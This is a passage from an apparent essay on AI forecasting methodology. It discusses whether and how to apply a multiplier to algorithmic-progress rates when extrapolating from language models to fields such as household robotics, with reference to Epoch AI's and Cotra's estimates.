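Such a gap can easily matter more than the multiplier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a field that needs four more orders of magnitude reaches the same ability four years later. Applying a multiplier of 0.66 to algorithmic progress of 3× a year removes only 0.16 OOM a year, or 1.6 OOM after a decade. So a field's present lag is not in itself a reason to choose a low multiplier.

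### When a multiplier is useful

The baseline and the multiplier could be combined into a single distribution for the rate in the target field. Epoch AI could have replaced both with an interval of 0.17 to 0.72 OOM a year and obtained nearly the same forecast. Keeping them separate lets readers see the adjustment and disagree with it. Anyone who rejects a multiplier of 0.66 can replace it with 1 and recalculate. Cotra's reduction is harder to notice because it is built into her halving time of 30 months, and readers learn of it only from her explanation.

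The multiplier also suits fields that nobody has measured. Household robotics and laboratory work have no reliable record of training compute, so a forecaster has little choice but to start from another field. The calculation is then most defensible over perhaps five to ten years in which compute in both fields keeps growing at about its past rate. The baseline has to be a rate for training compute, not for prices or samples.

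The original reason for a multiplier no longer applies to language models. A forecaster can start from a language-model rate and reduce it only for the difference between the measured tasks and the work of interest, stating the reason alongside the number. If the baseline later changes, the multiplier should stay the same only if it was based on a belief about the ratio between the fields, rather than about the rate in the target field.
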